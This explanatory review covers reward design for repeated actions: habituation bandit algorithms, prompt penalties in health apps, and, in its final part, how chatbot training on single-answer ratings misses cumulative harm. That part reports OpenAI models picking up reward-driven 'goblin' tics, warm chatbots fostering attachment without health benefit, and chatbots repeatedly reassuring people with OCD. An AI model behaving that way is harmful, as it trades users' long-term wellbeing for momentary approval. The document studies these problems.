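The agent can't observe satiation, so Leqi and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, infers it from rewards. It treats the first reward from an arm as the base reward because there is no satiation yet. Then it uses the same arm many times in a row and records how far each reward falls below the first.

Without noise, the first four reminders earn 5, 2, 0.5 and −0.25, so the drops are 0, 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Each drop predicts the next:

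next drop = 0.5 × drop + 3

A straight line fitted to these pairs has a slope of 0.5, which is the retention. Dividing the 3 by this slope gives the influence, 6. When the data are noisy, the algorithm fits the line by least squares, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of repetitions.

This is a harsh way to learn about people. The algorithm uses about 100 of every 1,000 steps to explore. If its two arms are reminding and resting, it sends 50 reminders in a row, with a total value of −38. Most people would turn off notifications well before the last one. Leqi and colleagues also discuss other ways to explore, such as rotating through the arms. Another weakness is that the algorithm treats the first reward as exact, when a person's reaction to a single reminder is weak evidence of their usual reaction.

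The algorithm's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. If T grows eightfold, regret grows about fourfold, so the average regret per step roughly halves. But this regret compares the agent with the best plan for the next block, starting from the state the agent has already reached, so it doesn't count the damage from earlier blocks. With blocks of one step, the myopic reminder agent has zero regret, even though over 1,000 steps it earns about 450 points less than an agent that reminds every second step. Leqi and colleagues warn that low one-step regret doesn't guarantee a high long-run reward.

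### Bandits with habituation and recovery

A model designed for health messages and advertising lets the reward depend on past use in more general ways. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, call it ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each action has a fixed quality θ and a hidden state x, which changes as follows:

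next x = Ax + B × (1 if the agent used the action, otherwise 0) + K

The model keeps x within a set range. For a message that people get used to, B is negative, so each use lowers x, and K helps x recover during rest. The expected reward can be any bounded function of θ and x that changes smoothly enough.

The designer has to supply A, B and K. The agent estimates only θ and the starting value of x, using maximum likelihood estimation to find the values that make its observed rewards most probable. Because the agent can calculate how x changes between uses, it doesn't need to repeat an action at regular intervals to learn about it.

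The ROGUE-UCB algorithm first tries every action once. At each later step, it calculates the highest current reward each action could plausibly have, given the data, and picks the action with the highest value. An action with little data has a wide range of plausible rewards, so the agent tries it again until it has more data. Mintz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, regret grows only with the logarithm of time, which is the best possible rate for ordinary bandits.

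ROGUE-UCB's logarithmic regret bound grows much more slowly than T^(2/3), but it holds only against a benchmark that knows the hidden values and picks the best immediate reward. ROGUE-UCB also chooses actions by their current reward alone. In the reminder example, which fits the model, an agent that had learned all the values would still behave like the myopic one. It would lose 0.45 per step compared with the best schedule, so its total loss would grow linearly with time.

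### Tests of ROGUE-UCB

Mintz and colleagues compared a tuned version of the algorithm, which has narrower ranges but no proof, with random choice and four standard methods. UCB1 assumes that rewards never change. D-UCB gives older rewards less weight, SW-UCB uses only rewards from a recent window, and EXP3 is designed for arbitrary sequences of rewards.

The first simulation consisted of 30 runs of 20,000 choices between two actions. ROGUE-UCB's regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of the other methods appeared to grow in proportion to time. EXP3 did about as well as random choice, and D-UCB and SW-UCB did worse. Those two methods are designed for rewards that change rarely and independently of the agent's choices, but here every choice changed the rewards.

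The second simulation used data from a five-month weight-loss trial in which 30 people received a phone app and clinic visits. The app sent one of five kinds of message each day, such as encouragement or health information. Mintz and colleagues fitted their model to each person's step counts and simulated 1,000 days of messages. ROGUE-UCB produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next-best method.

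Nobody in the trial received messages chosen by ROGUE-UCB, and the simulated patients followed the same equations that the algorithm assumes. The result shows how much the algorithm can gain if those equations are right, not whether real people would walk further. The agent also had to send a message every day, so the test supports varying messages rather than sending fewer. In the first simulation, the printed settings keep one action's chance of success between 55% and 69% and the other's between 62% and 69%, so overuse makes an action less helpful but never harmful.

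### Keeping enough variety for later analysis

An algorithm that quickly drops weak messages may leave researchers with too little data to tell whether those messages work. This is a problem in micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise whether each participant gets a message and which one. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) extends ROGUE to preserve statistical power, the probability that an analysis detects a real effect.

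Their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's quality and hidden state, draws one possible value from each distribution, and picks the action that looks best in that draw. Its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). To preserve power, Li and colleagues then adjust the probabilities so that every action keeps at least a minimum chance of being chosen. In a simplified form, with A between 0 and 1, this is

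minimum = (1/T) × [(1 + A)/(1 − A) + 2σ²q²/(NΔ²)]

Here T is the number of decisions per person, N is the number of people, σ measures the noise, Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and q depends on the error rates the researchers accept.

For example, a trial might have 15 people, 90 decisions per person, three actions, and σ and Δ both equal to 1. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, q is about 3.24. If A = 0.5, each action needs a probability of at least 5%. If A = 0.9, the minimum rises to 23%, because slow recovery makes it hard to separate a message's effect from the person's starting state. A longer trial lowers the whole minimum, but recruiting more people lowers only the second term in the brackets.

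Setting a minimum probability for each action can conflict with the need for rest. If the three actions are silence and two prompts, a 23% minimum forces the agent to send a prompt about 45% of the time, even to someone who badly needs a break. Li and colleagues suggest a lower minimum where messages are burdensome or risky. They also propose reducing it during a trial as evidence builds up, but they haven't developed that version.

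The method was tested in simulations based on a workplace trial. Every half hour, the agent chose whether to send no message, a prompt to stand or a prompt to move. The reward was the reduction in sitting time over the next half hour. Unlike the weight-loss simulation, these let the agent send no message, and a message could have a negative reward if the person then sat for longer.

Li and colleagues report that, without the minimum, ROGUE-TS gained nearly a minute of standing per half hour over the next-best method, although they also describe ROGUE-UCB's reward as close throughout. In the separate tests of power, the versions with a minimum reached the required power with lower regret than random choice, but the versions without it did not reach that power. The people were again simulated and followed the assumed equations.

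### Rewards that depend on the current run

In Laforgue and colleagues' last-switch-dependent bandits, an arm's reward depends only on how many rounds in a row it has been used or rested. The reward can't rise during an unbroken run of uses, but it can follow any pattern during rest. For example, a weekly summary could be more welcome after seven days than after six or eight. A decayed trace can't represent this pattern because its effect only fades.

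This freedom makes it riskier for an agent to be greedy, always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. In one of Laforgue and colleagues' examples, an action is worth 1 after any rest and a tiny amount, say 0.01, when repeated, while the alternative is always worth 0. A greedy agent repeats the first action and earns 1.99 in 100 steps, while an agent that alternates earns 50. For a related model in which recovery is fastest at first and then slows down, they cite a proof by Kleinberg and Immorlica that greedy choice earns at least half of the best total. That guarantee does not hold without the restriction on recovery.

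Since finding the best schedule is NP-hard, the algorithm looks for a good block of d steps to repeat. With K actions whose value doesn't depend on the length of a run, some repeated block comes within K/d of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For five actions and a block of 50 steps, the gap is at most 0.1. When the algorithm estimates a block's value, it leaves out the reward from the first use of each action, because that reward depends on the previous block. Its total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(3/4) if it can find the best block for its current estimates. That problem is also hard, but an approximate method found the best block in every case tested.

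A small simulation illustrates the benefit of planning. One action was worth 0.95 if the agent used it exactly three steps after its last use, and nothing otherwise. Another was worth 0.96 after at least nine steps. A greedy agent that knew all the values used the first action at steps 3 and 6, then chose the second at step 9 because it was worth slightly more. The agent therefore missed the three-step interval and never earned the 0.95 again. Laforgue and colleagues' algorithm learned to keep to the interval and earned more in total.

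### What if the model of recovery is wrong?

All three models can represent harm if resting is one of the arms, but they make different assumptions about how it builds up.

| Model | How it can represent harm | Main assumption | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebounding bandits | Reward falls below zero | One fading trace per arm, with a straight-line effect | Misses slower effects and fatigue shared between arms |
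| ROGUE | Reward falls below zero, within fixed limits | The designer knows how the hidden state changes | Blames the action for harm caused by poor spacing |
| Last-switch-dependent | Reward falls below the reward for resting, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Any rest wipes out the length of the previous run | Takes short breaks between long, harmful runs |

The last-switch-dependent model assigns a reminder the same value after one use and one rest as after ten uses and one rest, which can be a severe error. If 90% of the trace survives each step, the reminder is worth 2.3 in the first case and −12.6 in the second.

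Misjudging the rate of recovery also reduces the agent's reward, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the agent believes that half of the trace survives each step, so it sends a reminder every second step. If 90% actually survives, each reminder ends up being worth −9.2, or −4.6 per step. If the agent instead believes that 90% survives when only half does, it sends a reminder every tenth step and averages 0.5 per step instead of 1.5. It misses some of the benefit but does no harm.

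Explore-Estimate-Plan could correct the first mistake because it estimates retention from data, but ROGUE-UCB could not because it takes the dynamics as given. From rewards of −9.2, ROGUE-UCB would infer that even a fresh reminder is worth −7.2, when the true value is 5, and would probably stop sending reminders altogether. When the rate is uncertain, it is safer to start with long rests and shorten them only if people's responses show that they recover faster.

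## How have health apps put a price on sending too many prompts?

Some phone apps prompt people to brush their teeth, take a walk or choose food with less salt. These apps directly test reward design for repeated actions, because each prompt may help now but make later ones less effective. An agent that planned ahead could allow for this, but a clinical trial gives it little data for learning how each prompt changes a person's later responses. The toothbrushing app Oralytics makes two decisions a day for 70 days, or 140 per person. Brushing is also erratic, and people skipped 48% of their brushing sessions in one of the earlier studies the app's designers used. The team also can't easily change the algorithm once a registered trial has begun.

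The designers of Oralytics therefore kept a myopic bandit agent and charged it for prompts that were likely to do harm later.

### How can a charge replace planning?

In the reminder example, where a reminder is worth 5 − 3z and the trace z halves at every step, the myopic agent sends reminders too close together. Suppose the designer subtracts a fixed 2.1 from the agent's reward for each reminder, so that it sends one only if the reminder's immediate value is above 2.1. The first reminder is worth 5, so the agent sends it. A second reminder at the next step would be worth 2, so the agent waits. One step later, a reminder is worth 3.5, so the agent sends it. The agent still doesn't look ahead, but it settles on sending a reminder every second step, which is the best fixed spacing.

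On that schedule, each reminder brings 3 points now and takes 2 from later reminders, so it is worth sending. An extra reminder in one of the gaps would lose more than the 1 point it brings. A planning agent would work out the gain and the loss each time. The myopic agent only needs a penalty between 1 and 3 points per reminder, so that it still sends reminders that bring 3 points but not those that bring 1.

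| Charge per reminder | Long-run schedule | Average real value per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two reminders, one rest | 1.05 |
| 2.1 | Every second step | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | Every third step | 1.38 |
| 4.5 | Every fourth step | 1.15 |
| Above 5 | No reminders | 0 |

The last column leaves out the charge itself, which influences the agent's choices but isn't a loss to the person. A charge of 4.7 gives a worse result than no charge, and above 5 even the first reminder isn't worth sending.

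Within those limits, the charge doesn't have to be exact. If 90% of the trace survives each step instead of half, the same charge of 2.1 makes the agent wait seven or eight steps between reminders. It then averages 0.30 per step, compared with 0.04 without a charge and 0.32 for the best fixed spacing.

### The charge in Oralytics

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set the reward for each decision to

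reward = brushing quality − cost

Brushing quality is the number of seconds the person brushed, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost is zero if the agent sends no prompt. If it sends one, the cost is

ξ₁ × [recent brushing > 111 and recent prompts > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [recent prompts > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Recent brushing and recent prompts are weighted averages over the last 14 decisions (one week), with a weight of about 11% on the latest decision and about 4% on the oldest. The average for prompts is roughly the share of recent decisions that resulted in a prompt. The team planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100, which gives the following penalties for sending a prompt.

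| Recent prompts | Recent brushing up to 111 seconds | Recent brushing above 111 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 200 |

If someone starts with no recent prompts and then gets one on every occasion, their measure of recent prompts passes 0.5 after six prompts and 0.8 after ten. The penalty therefore starts with the seventh consecutive prompt for a good brusher and the eleventh for everyone else.

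The penalty is measured in seconds of brushing, and dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. A prompt with a penalty of 100 therefore raises the reward only if it adds more than 100 seconds, which it could hardly do without turning a skipped session into a nearly full one. In practice the penalty acts much like a limit, because it applies only above the threshold and makes prompts there almost never worthwhile. The agent doesn't learn such a sharp limit, though. It predicts rewards with a linear model in which recent prompts are one of the inputs, and a straight line can't jump at 0.8, so penalties for heavily prompted people will also lower the predicted value of prompts for people somewhat below the threshold.

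Trella and colleagues show how the cost relates to planning. A planning agent sends a prompt if

expected gain in brushing now > γ × (expected future value without the prompt − expected future value with it)

An ordinary bandit treats the right-hand side, the later harm from sending a prompt, as zero. Subtracting a penalty from the reward replaces that zero with the designer's estimate of the harm, so the agent doesn't have to learn one. Trella and colleagues call this a crude proxy. They judge the algorithm by total brushing quality, without subtracting the penalty, so the penalty is only worth including if it improves brushing.

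### Choosing the size of the charge

The team tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulation, using a model of everyday brushing fitted to each of 13 people from an earlier study. Nobody in that study had received prompts, so the team had to assume how much prompts would help. They also assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse and can do harm only by making later prompts less effective.

Simulated people habituated when they passed the thresholds in the cost formula. Prompts then had 80%, 50% or none of their original effect on them, depending on the version of the simulation. A week later, the simulation checked again and either reduced the effect further or restored it in full.

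Each simulated trial had 72 people, and the team ran 100 trials for every combination of charges. Brushing was worst with no charge in all three versions, both on average and for the person at the 25th percentile. The best charges were higher when habituation was stronger. The extra charge for good brushers, ξ₁, didn't always help. When habituation was mild, average brushing was best with ξ₁ at zero. Brushing at the 25th percentile was too, since people who brush poorly rarely trigger that charge. The team chose 100 for both charges as a compromise and planned to review the values as more data came in.

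These results depend heavily on the simulated people tiring at exactly the points where the penalty begins. They show that the penalty helps if the experts have guessed the thresholds correctly. Simulating people who tired at 0.3, or who never tired, would have shown how much harm a wrong guess does.

### What has the Oralytics trial found?

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people, 72 of whom had usable data (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). The agent updated one shared model every Sunday from everyone's results.

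The agent learned that prompts help in some situations and not in others. They appeared to help in the evening when someone had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received prompts 20% of the time and hadn't opened the app the day before. They appeared not to help in the morning when someone had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. To check whether these patterns arose by chance, the team simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in the situation being tested. In both cases, the real results differed clearly from the simulated ones. The agent also seemed to have learned that prompts help in the morning when someone had been brushing poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time and hadn't opened the app, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

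The two reliable situations differ in four ways, so comparing them doesn't show that recent prompts made the difference. The 20% and 45% are the first and third quartiles of recent prompts in the trial, so people were at or below 45% about three quarters of the time. The lowest planned threshold for the penalty was 50%, so the penalty can have applied directly to only a minority of decisions. The penalty may have kept prompting down, or the agent may have estimated little benefit from prompting more often.

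The trial can't show whether the charge improved brushing. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), it had a single arm, so nobody used a version without the charge. The agent randomised each prompt, which lets researchers estimate a prompt's effect on the next brushing session. Trella and colleagues left the effect on brushing to a separate, pre-specified analysis. A follow-up trial will compare 230 people with and without the coaching, but it tests the whole package, so it won't isolate the effect of the charge either. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a completion date of September 2027.

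The penalty for sending too many prompts also depends on up-to-date information reaching the phone. Every morning the system draws up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and the phone downloads it when the person opens the app. Otherwise the phone keeps following the last schedule it received. After its first two weeks, each schedule gives every prompt a 50% chance of being sent (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). This keeps the trial running when software fails, but someone who is tired of the app and has stopped opening it will also get prompts at this fixed rate after two weeks.

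### Declining response in HeartSteps

HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, provides better evidence that responses decline. Its first trial followed 37 sedentary adults for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending an activity suggestion. Because the timing was random, the effect of a suggestion can be measured by comparing steps over the next 30 minutes when the app sent one and when it didn't.

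Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, found that a suggestion raised the step count by 66% at the start of the study but by an average of only 14% over the whole study, a result of borderline statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk raised it by 107% at the start and by 24% on average. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

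These figures show the benefit shrinking but not reversing, and they don't establish why. In a master's thesis that models the trial, Gotzian (2023) notes that people's overall steps stayed constant while the immediate effect of suggestions fell. His model explains this by assuming that people habituate to the notifications and also internalize the message, so they walk without being told. If people are internalizing the message, some of the decline is a success, and a rest from suggestions would not restore that part of the effect or need to.

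### Estimating the price from data

The second version of HeartSteps tracks recent suggestions with a "dosage" variable. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a running total that keeps 95% of its value from one decision to the next and goes up by 1 if the app has sent any suggestion in between. It counts both kinds of suggestion because either can be a burden. In data from the first trial, a higher dosage was associated with a smaller immediate effect and with fewer steps later on. The team chose the decay rate of 0.95 after trying several on those data.

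At five decisions a day, half of the dosage fades in just under three days. If the app sends prompts at a steady rate, the dosage levels off within about two weeks. The dosage can therefore represent the fatigue that follows a busy few days, but it can't by itself explain a response that keeps weakening for six weeks.

In Oralytics people set the price of a prompt, whereas in HeartSteps the agent estimates it. Each night it builds a simplified model of the person in which a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, and the weather, location and other circumstances are random. From this it calculates

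price at the current dosage = γ × (expected future reward after no suggestion − expected future reward after a suggestion)

It then blends the result with an estimate from the first trial, because one person's data are noisy. The next day, the chance of sending a suggestion equals the probability, given the data so far, that its immediate benefit exceeds the penalty for sending it. The team limited this chance to between 10% and 80% so that the agent would keep learning.

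In simulations built from the first trial, this agent earned more reward for 29 of 37 people than a bandit with no penalty for prompting. It also used a more robust method to estimate the immediate effect, so the simulations don't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

A pilot with eight people exposed two weaknesses. One person responded strongly at first, but the response began to fall around 10 July, and the agent didn't start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July, some 30 decisions later. The penalty for sending too many was reducing the number of suggestions, but Liao and colleagues thought the reduction should have been larger. Another person didn't respond to suggestions at all. The estimated benefit dropped below zero, yet the chance of sending a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%, which the team considered too high for an app meant for long-term use.

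The discount factor, γ, may partly explain why the penalty was too low. Tuning the agent in simulation always led to a γ of 0.9 per decision, because looking further ahead makes the estimates noisier. But if each suggestion's later harm is proportional to the dosage it leaves behind, a γ of 0.9 counts only about 31% of that harm. So an estimated penalty isn't necessarily more accurate than one set by experts, and discounting can make it predictably too low.

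### Accepting fewer messages late in a trial

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that can send people with high blood pressure a notification when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that they wanted people to choose food with less salt, but the phone can't detect that. They instead reward the agent if the person opens the app within 30 minutes.

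The team expects this substitute to work well in the first few months and less well towards the end. By then, some people may choose low-salt food without consulting the app. Their notifications would go unanswered, so the agent would send fewer than the team would like, even though a reminder might still help someone keep up the habit. The team accepted this because by then people may also have grown used to the notifications or find them a burden.

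The reward thus falls late in the trial without an explicit penalty. This drop is convenient, but it is an error because the agent can't distinguish a person who has learned the habit from one who has given up on both the app and the diet. The reward also doesn't penalize annoyance. If a notification makes someone slightly more likely to open the app, sending it raises the expected reward, however unwelcome it is.

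The agent also adapts slowly. It sends notifications with a probability of 80% for the first two months, and updates each person's probabilities only twice, at two and four months. People visit shops and restaurants two to four times a week, so more frequent updates would have little new data to use, and each update costs money to compute. A person therefore gets perhaps 14 to 28 messages in the first two months. On the same schedule, an app with five decisions a day would send more than 200 before its first update.

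After two months, the trial randomly assigns people who receive notifications either to stay on the fixed 80% or to switch to the learning agent, so researchers can compare the two methods.

### Who decides how many prompts are too many?

In Oralytics, dental and behavioural experts set the thresholds. The 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, but the experts chose 0.5 and 0.8 by judgement. The lower threshold for good brushers rests on the belief that they get annoyed sooner, which is plausible, since they need the prompts less. It is also fair, because people who brush badly can receive more prompts before the agent is penalised. But two people with the same brushing record get the same threshold, even if one welcomes every prompt and the other is about to delete the app.

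An alternative is to learn a separate policy for each person, but 140 decisions aren't much to learn from. In a simulation based on the trial data, Trella and colleagues found that average brushing was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models. For the person at the 25th percentile, the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Sharing data was therefore no worse, but this is little evidence that people are alike. HeartSteps learned separately for each person, and its agent took about six days to react to one person's fatigue. Liao and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar people to speed this up, and sending fewer suggestions when there isn't enough evidence that they work.

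People could also tell the app when they are getting too many prompts. In both Oralytics and HeartSteps, participants chose or reported the times of day that determined when messages could arrive, but the researchers decided how many were too many. Answering a question such as "Would you like fewer of these?" takes one tap and could reveal more about a person's tolerance than weeks of noisy step counts. The app could use the answer to set that person's threshold, or to raise the penalty for sending prompts without stopping them altogether.

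Oralytics also had a safeguard that didn't depend on the reward. Trella and colleagues describe how staff checked each day how many prompts each participant received and contacted the engineers if the number went above an upper limit or below a lower one. The lower limit matters because an agent with too high a penalty for prompts stops sending them, and people rarely complain about missing reminders.

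## Why do ratings of single chatbot answers miss the harm of repetition?

Staff could count the prompts in Oralytics because prompts were the only action the agent chose. A chatbot repeats smaller things, such as a compliment, a joke or a reassuring answer, and the usual reward for training chatbots doesn't account for how many times the chatbot has repeated them.

In part of that training, people compare or score answers from a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write answers that the reward model scores highly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that such methods rely heavily on real-time judgements of individual answers and don't consider delayed or cumulative effects.

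Suppose a goblin metaphor adds 2 points to an answer if the reader hasn't seen one that week, and each one they have already read lowers the value of the next by 0.5. If one person reads 20 answers in a week, the total value is highest when four or five contain the metaphor, and it is −55 when all 20 do. But if 20 raters read one answer each, every rater is seeing the metaphor for the first time, so it adds 40 points in total, and the chatbot that scores highest is the one that uses it in every answer.

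More raters wouldn't help, because their average would settle closer to 2, which is the right score for the first goblin joke but wrong for the tenth. More careful raters wouldn't help either, because a single answer doesn't show how many others contain the same joke.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Since the model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time, because one goblin in an answer was harmless or even charming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

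Most mentions of "goblin" came from one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality whose instructions told the model to be playful. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as a response from outside that setting.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to contain more goblins, but training would have made goblins more common either way.

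OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company thinks later training added to the problem. It reused some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Outputs that mentioned goblins taught the model to mention them more often, and some of the new outputs could become examples in turn. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

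In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained their names. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to curb mentions of goblins.

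Two separate failures produced this result. First, the reward favoured another mention of a goblin however many the model had already made, so even people who had chosen the Nerdy personality would have seen too many. Second, a habit learned in one setting spread to others, and a goblin in a formal report is unwelcome even if it is the first the reader has seen. Solving both problems would have required limiting how often the model mentioned goblins and also keeping the habit inside the Nerdy setting. Reusing the model's outputs as training data made both problems worse.

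OpenAI's remedies remove the incentive to use particular words. This is fine for "goblin" because users don't need the word, but it would work poorly for encouragement or apologies, which people want in moderation. Even the creature words needed some care, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

OpenAI measured how often the word "goblin" appeared, but it doesn't report how people's reactions changed as they saw it more often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's reactions over time, but to a chatbot's whole manner rather than to one word.

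The researchers used a steering vector to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal settings are public. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. This one controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. Its strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (very warm), and 0 left the model unchanged.

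In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. People were randomly assigned to versions but not to trials, so comparing one conversation with a month of them gives weaker evidence than comparing versions.

Different people used different versions, and over the month the warm versions averaged 7.4 points higher for engagement than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. But engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. By the same measure, the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28.

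Researchers have to follow the same versions from session to session to see the effect of repeated exposure. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

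| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold, on average | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all versions, and faster for warm ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all versions, and faster for warm ones |

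The main measure of attachment was sadness at the end of conversations. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week of the study, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, which may partly explain it. But other results suggest growing attachment too. The odds that someone would take the time to say goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. People who had used a warm version for a month also reported a 5.8-point stronger wish for future AI companionship, while a single conversation had no clear effect on this wish a month later.

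None of this made people discernibly healthier. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations on either side, so any average benefit or harm was probably very small. But averages can hide differences between people, and about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person did so for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

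Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run. But people still rated the warm versions higher after 20 sessions. If the trend had continued linearly, the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, though nobody tested that many. Within the month, then, using later ratings of engagement would have reduced the reward for warmth without reversing it. The researchers had to ask different questions to find out that people were becoming attached without becoming healthier.

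### Repeated reassurance

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts and repeat certain behaviours, called compulsions, to relieve the distress. One common compulsion is asking for reassurance that the door is locked, that their hands are clean or that a mark isn't cancer. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, a review of research from before chatbots, reassurance lowers anxiety only temporarily. In the long term it helps to maintain the disorder, because the person doesn't find out that the feared outcome wouldn't have happened.

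Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain how repeated reassurance can interfere with treatment. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological therapy for OCD, patients face what they fear without carrying out the compulsion. They have to stay uncertain long enough to learn that they can bear it and that no disaster follows. If relatives keep answering the same questions, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well. Relatives eventually tire or refuse, but a chatbot answers within seconds, and the patient can rephrase the question until the answer feels certain enough.

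A series of kind answers can add up to harm. Suppose each answer lowers a person's anxiety by 4 points for that episode but raises it by 1 point in every later episode. Over ten episodes, the answers remove 40 points and add 45, so the person has more anxiety in total than if nobody had answered. Yet every answer, including the tenth, brings 4 points of relief at the moment when someone might rate it. The numbers are invented, but clinicians describe this pattern. The person's request isn't good evidence that another answer would help, because asking is part of the disorder.

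The evidence that chatbots do this is still limited. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from an online forum for people with OCD, and 31 described compulsions involving AI. Some people asked how to stop. One wrote that their friends probably thought they were better, because they now sent their worries to ChatGPT instead. Others said AI helped them, and one reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them. Barkhuff chose the posts by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and coded them alone, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

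*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her twenties with generalized anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, revised them, and asked again. She felt more confident at first but came to trust her own judgement less. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was just saying that. One patient's account can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

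Repetition may be a bigger problem than the content of the answers. In a teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use, a 17-year-old with OCD repeatedly uploads photographs of marks on his skin. The AI's answers are measured and medically reasonable, and each brings brief relief, but a new mark starts another round of checking. A rater who saw only one of these answers would have good reason to approve of it. The case is meant for clinicians to discuss, so it illustrates the problem but does not prove it.

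People with OCD can also seek endless reassurance from sources other than chatbots. For *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* (2026), Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues interviewed 24 adults with OCD in 2024 and heard about compulsive checking on search engines, social media and health websites. Zaboski and colleagues also say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI blocks the learning that therapy depends on. Their argument rests on the similarity between reassurance from AI and reassurance from people.

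In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored how concerning each answer was. The scores rose as conversations went on, but they were lowest for simulated users with OCD and for users of any kind who mainly wanted reassurance. The chatbots gave OCD users more concerning answers when those users asked for help with something risky or sought to depend on the chatbot.

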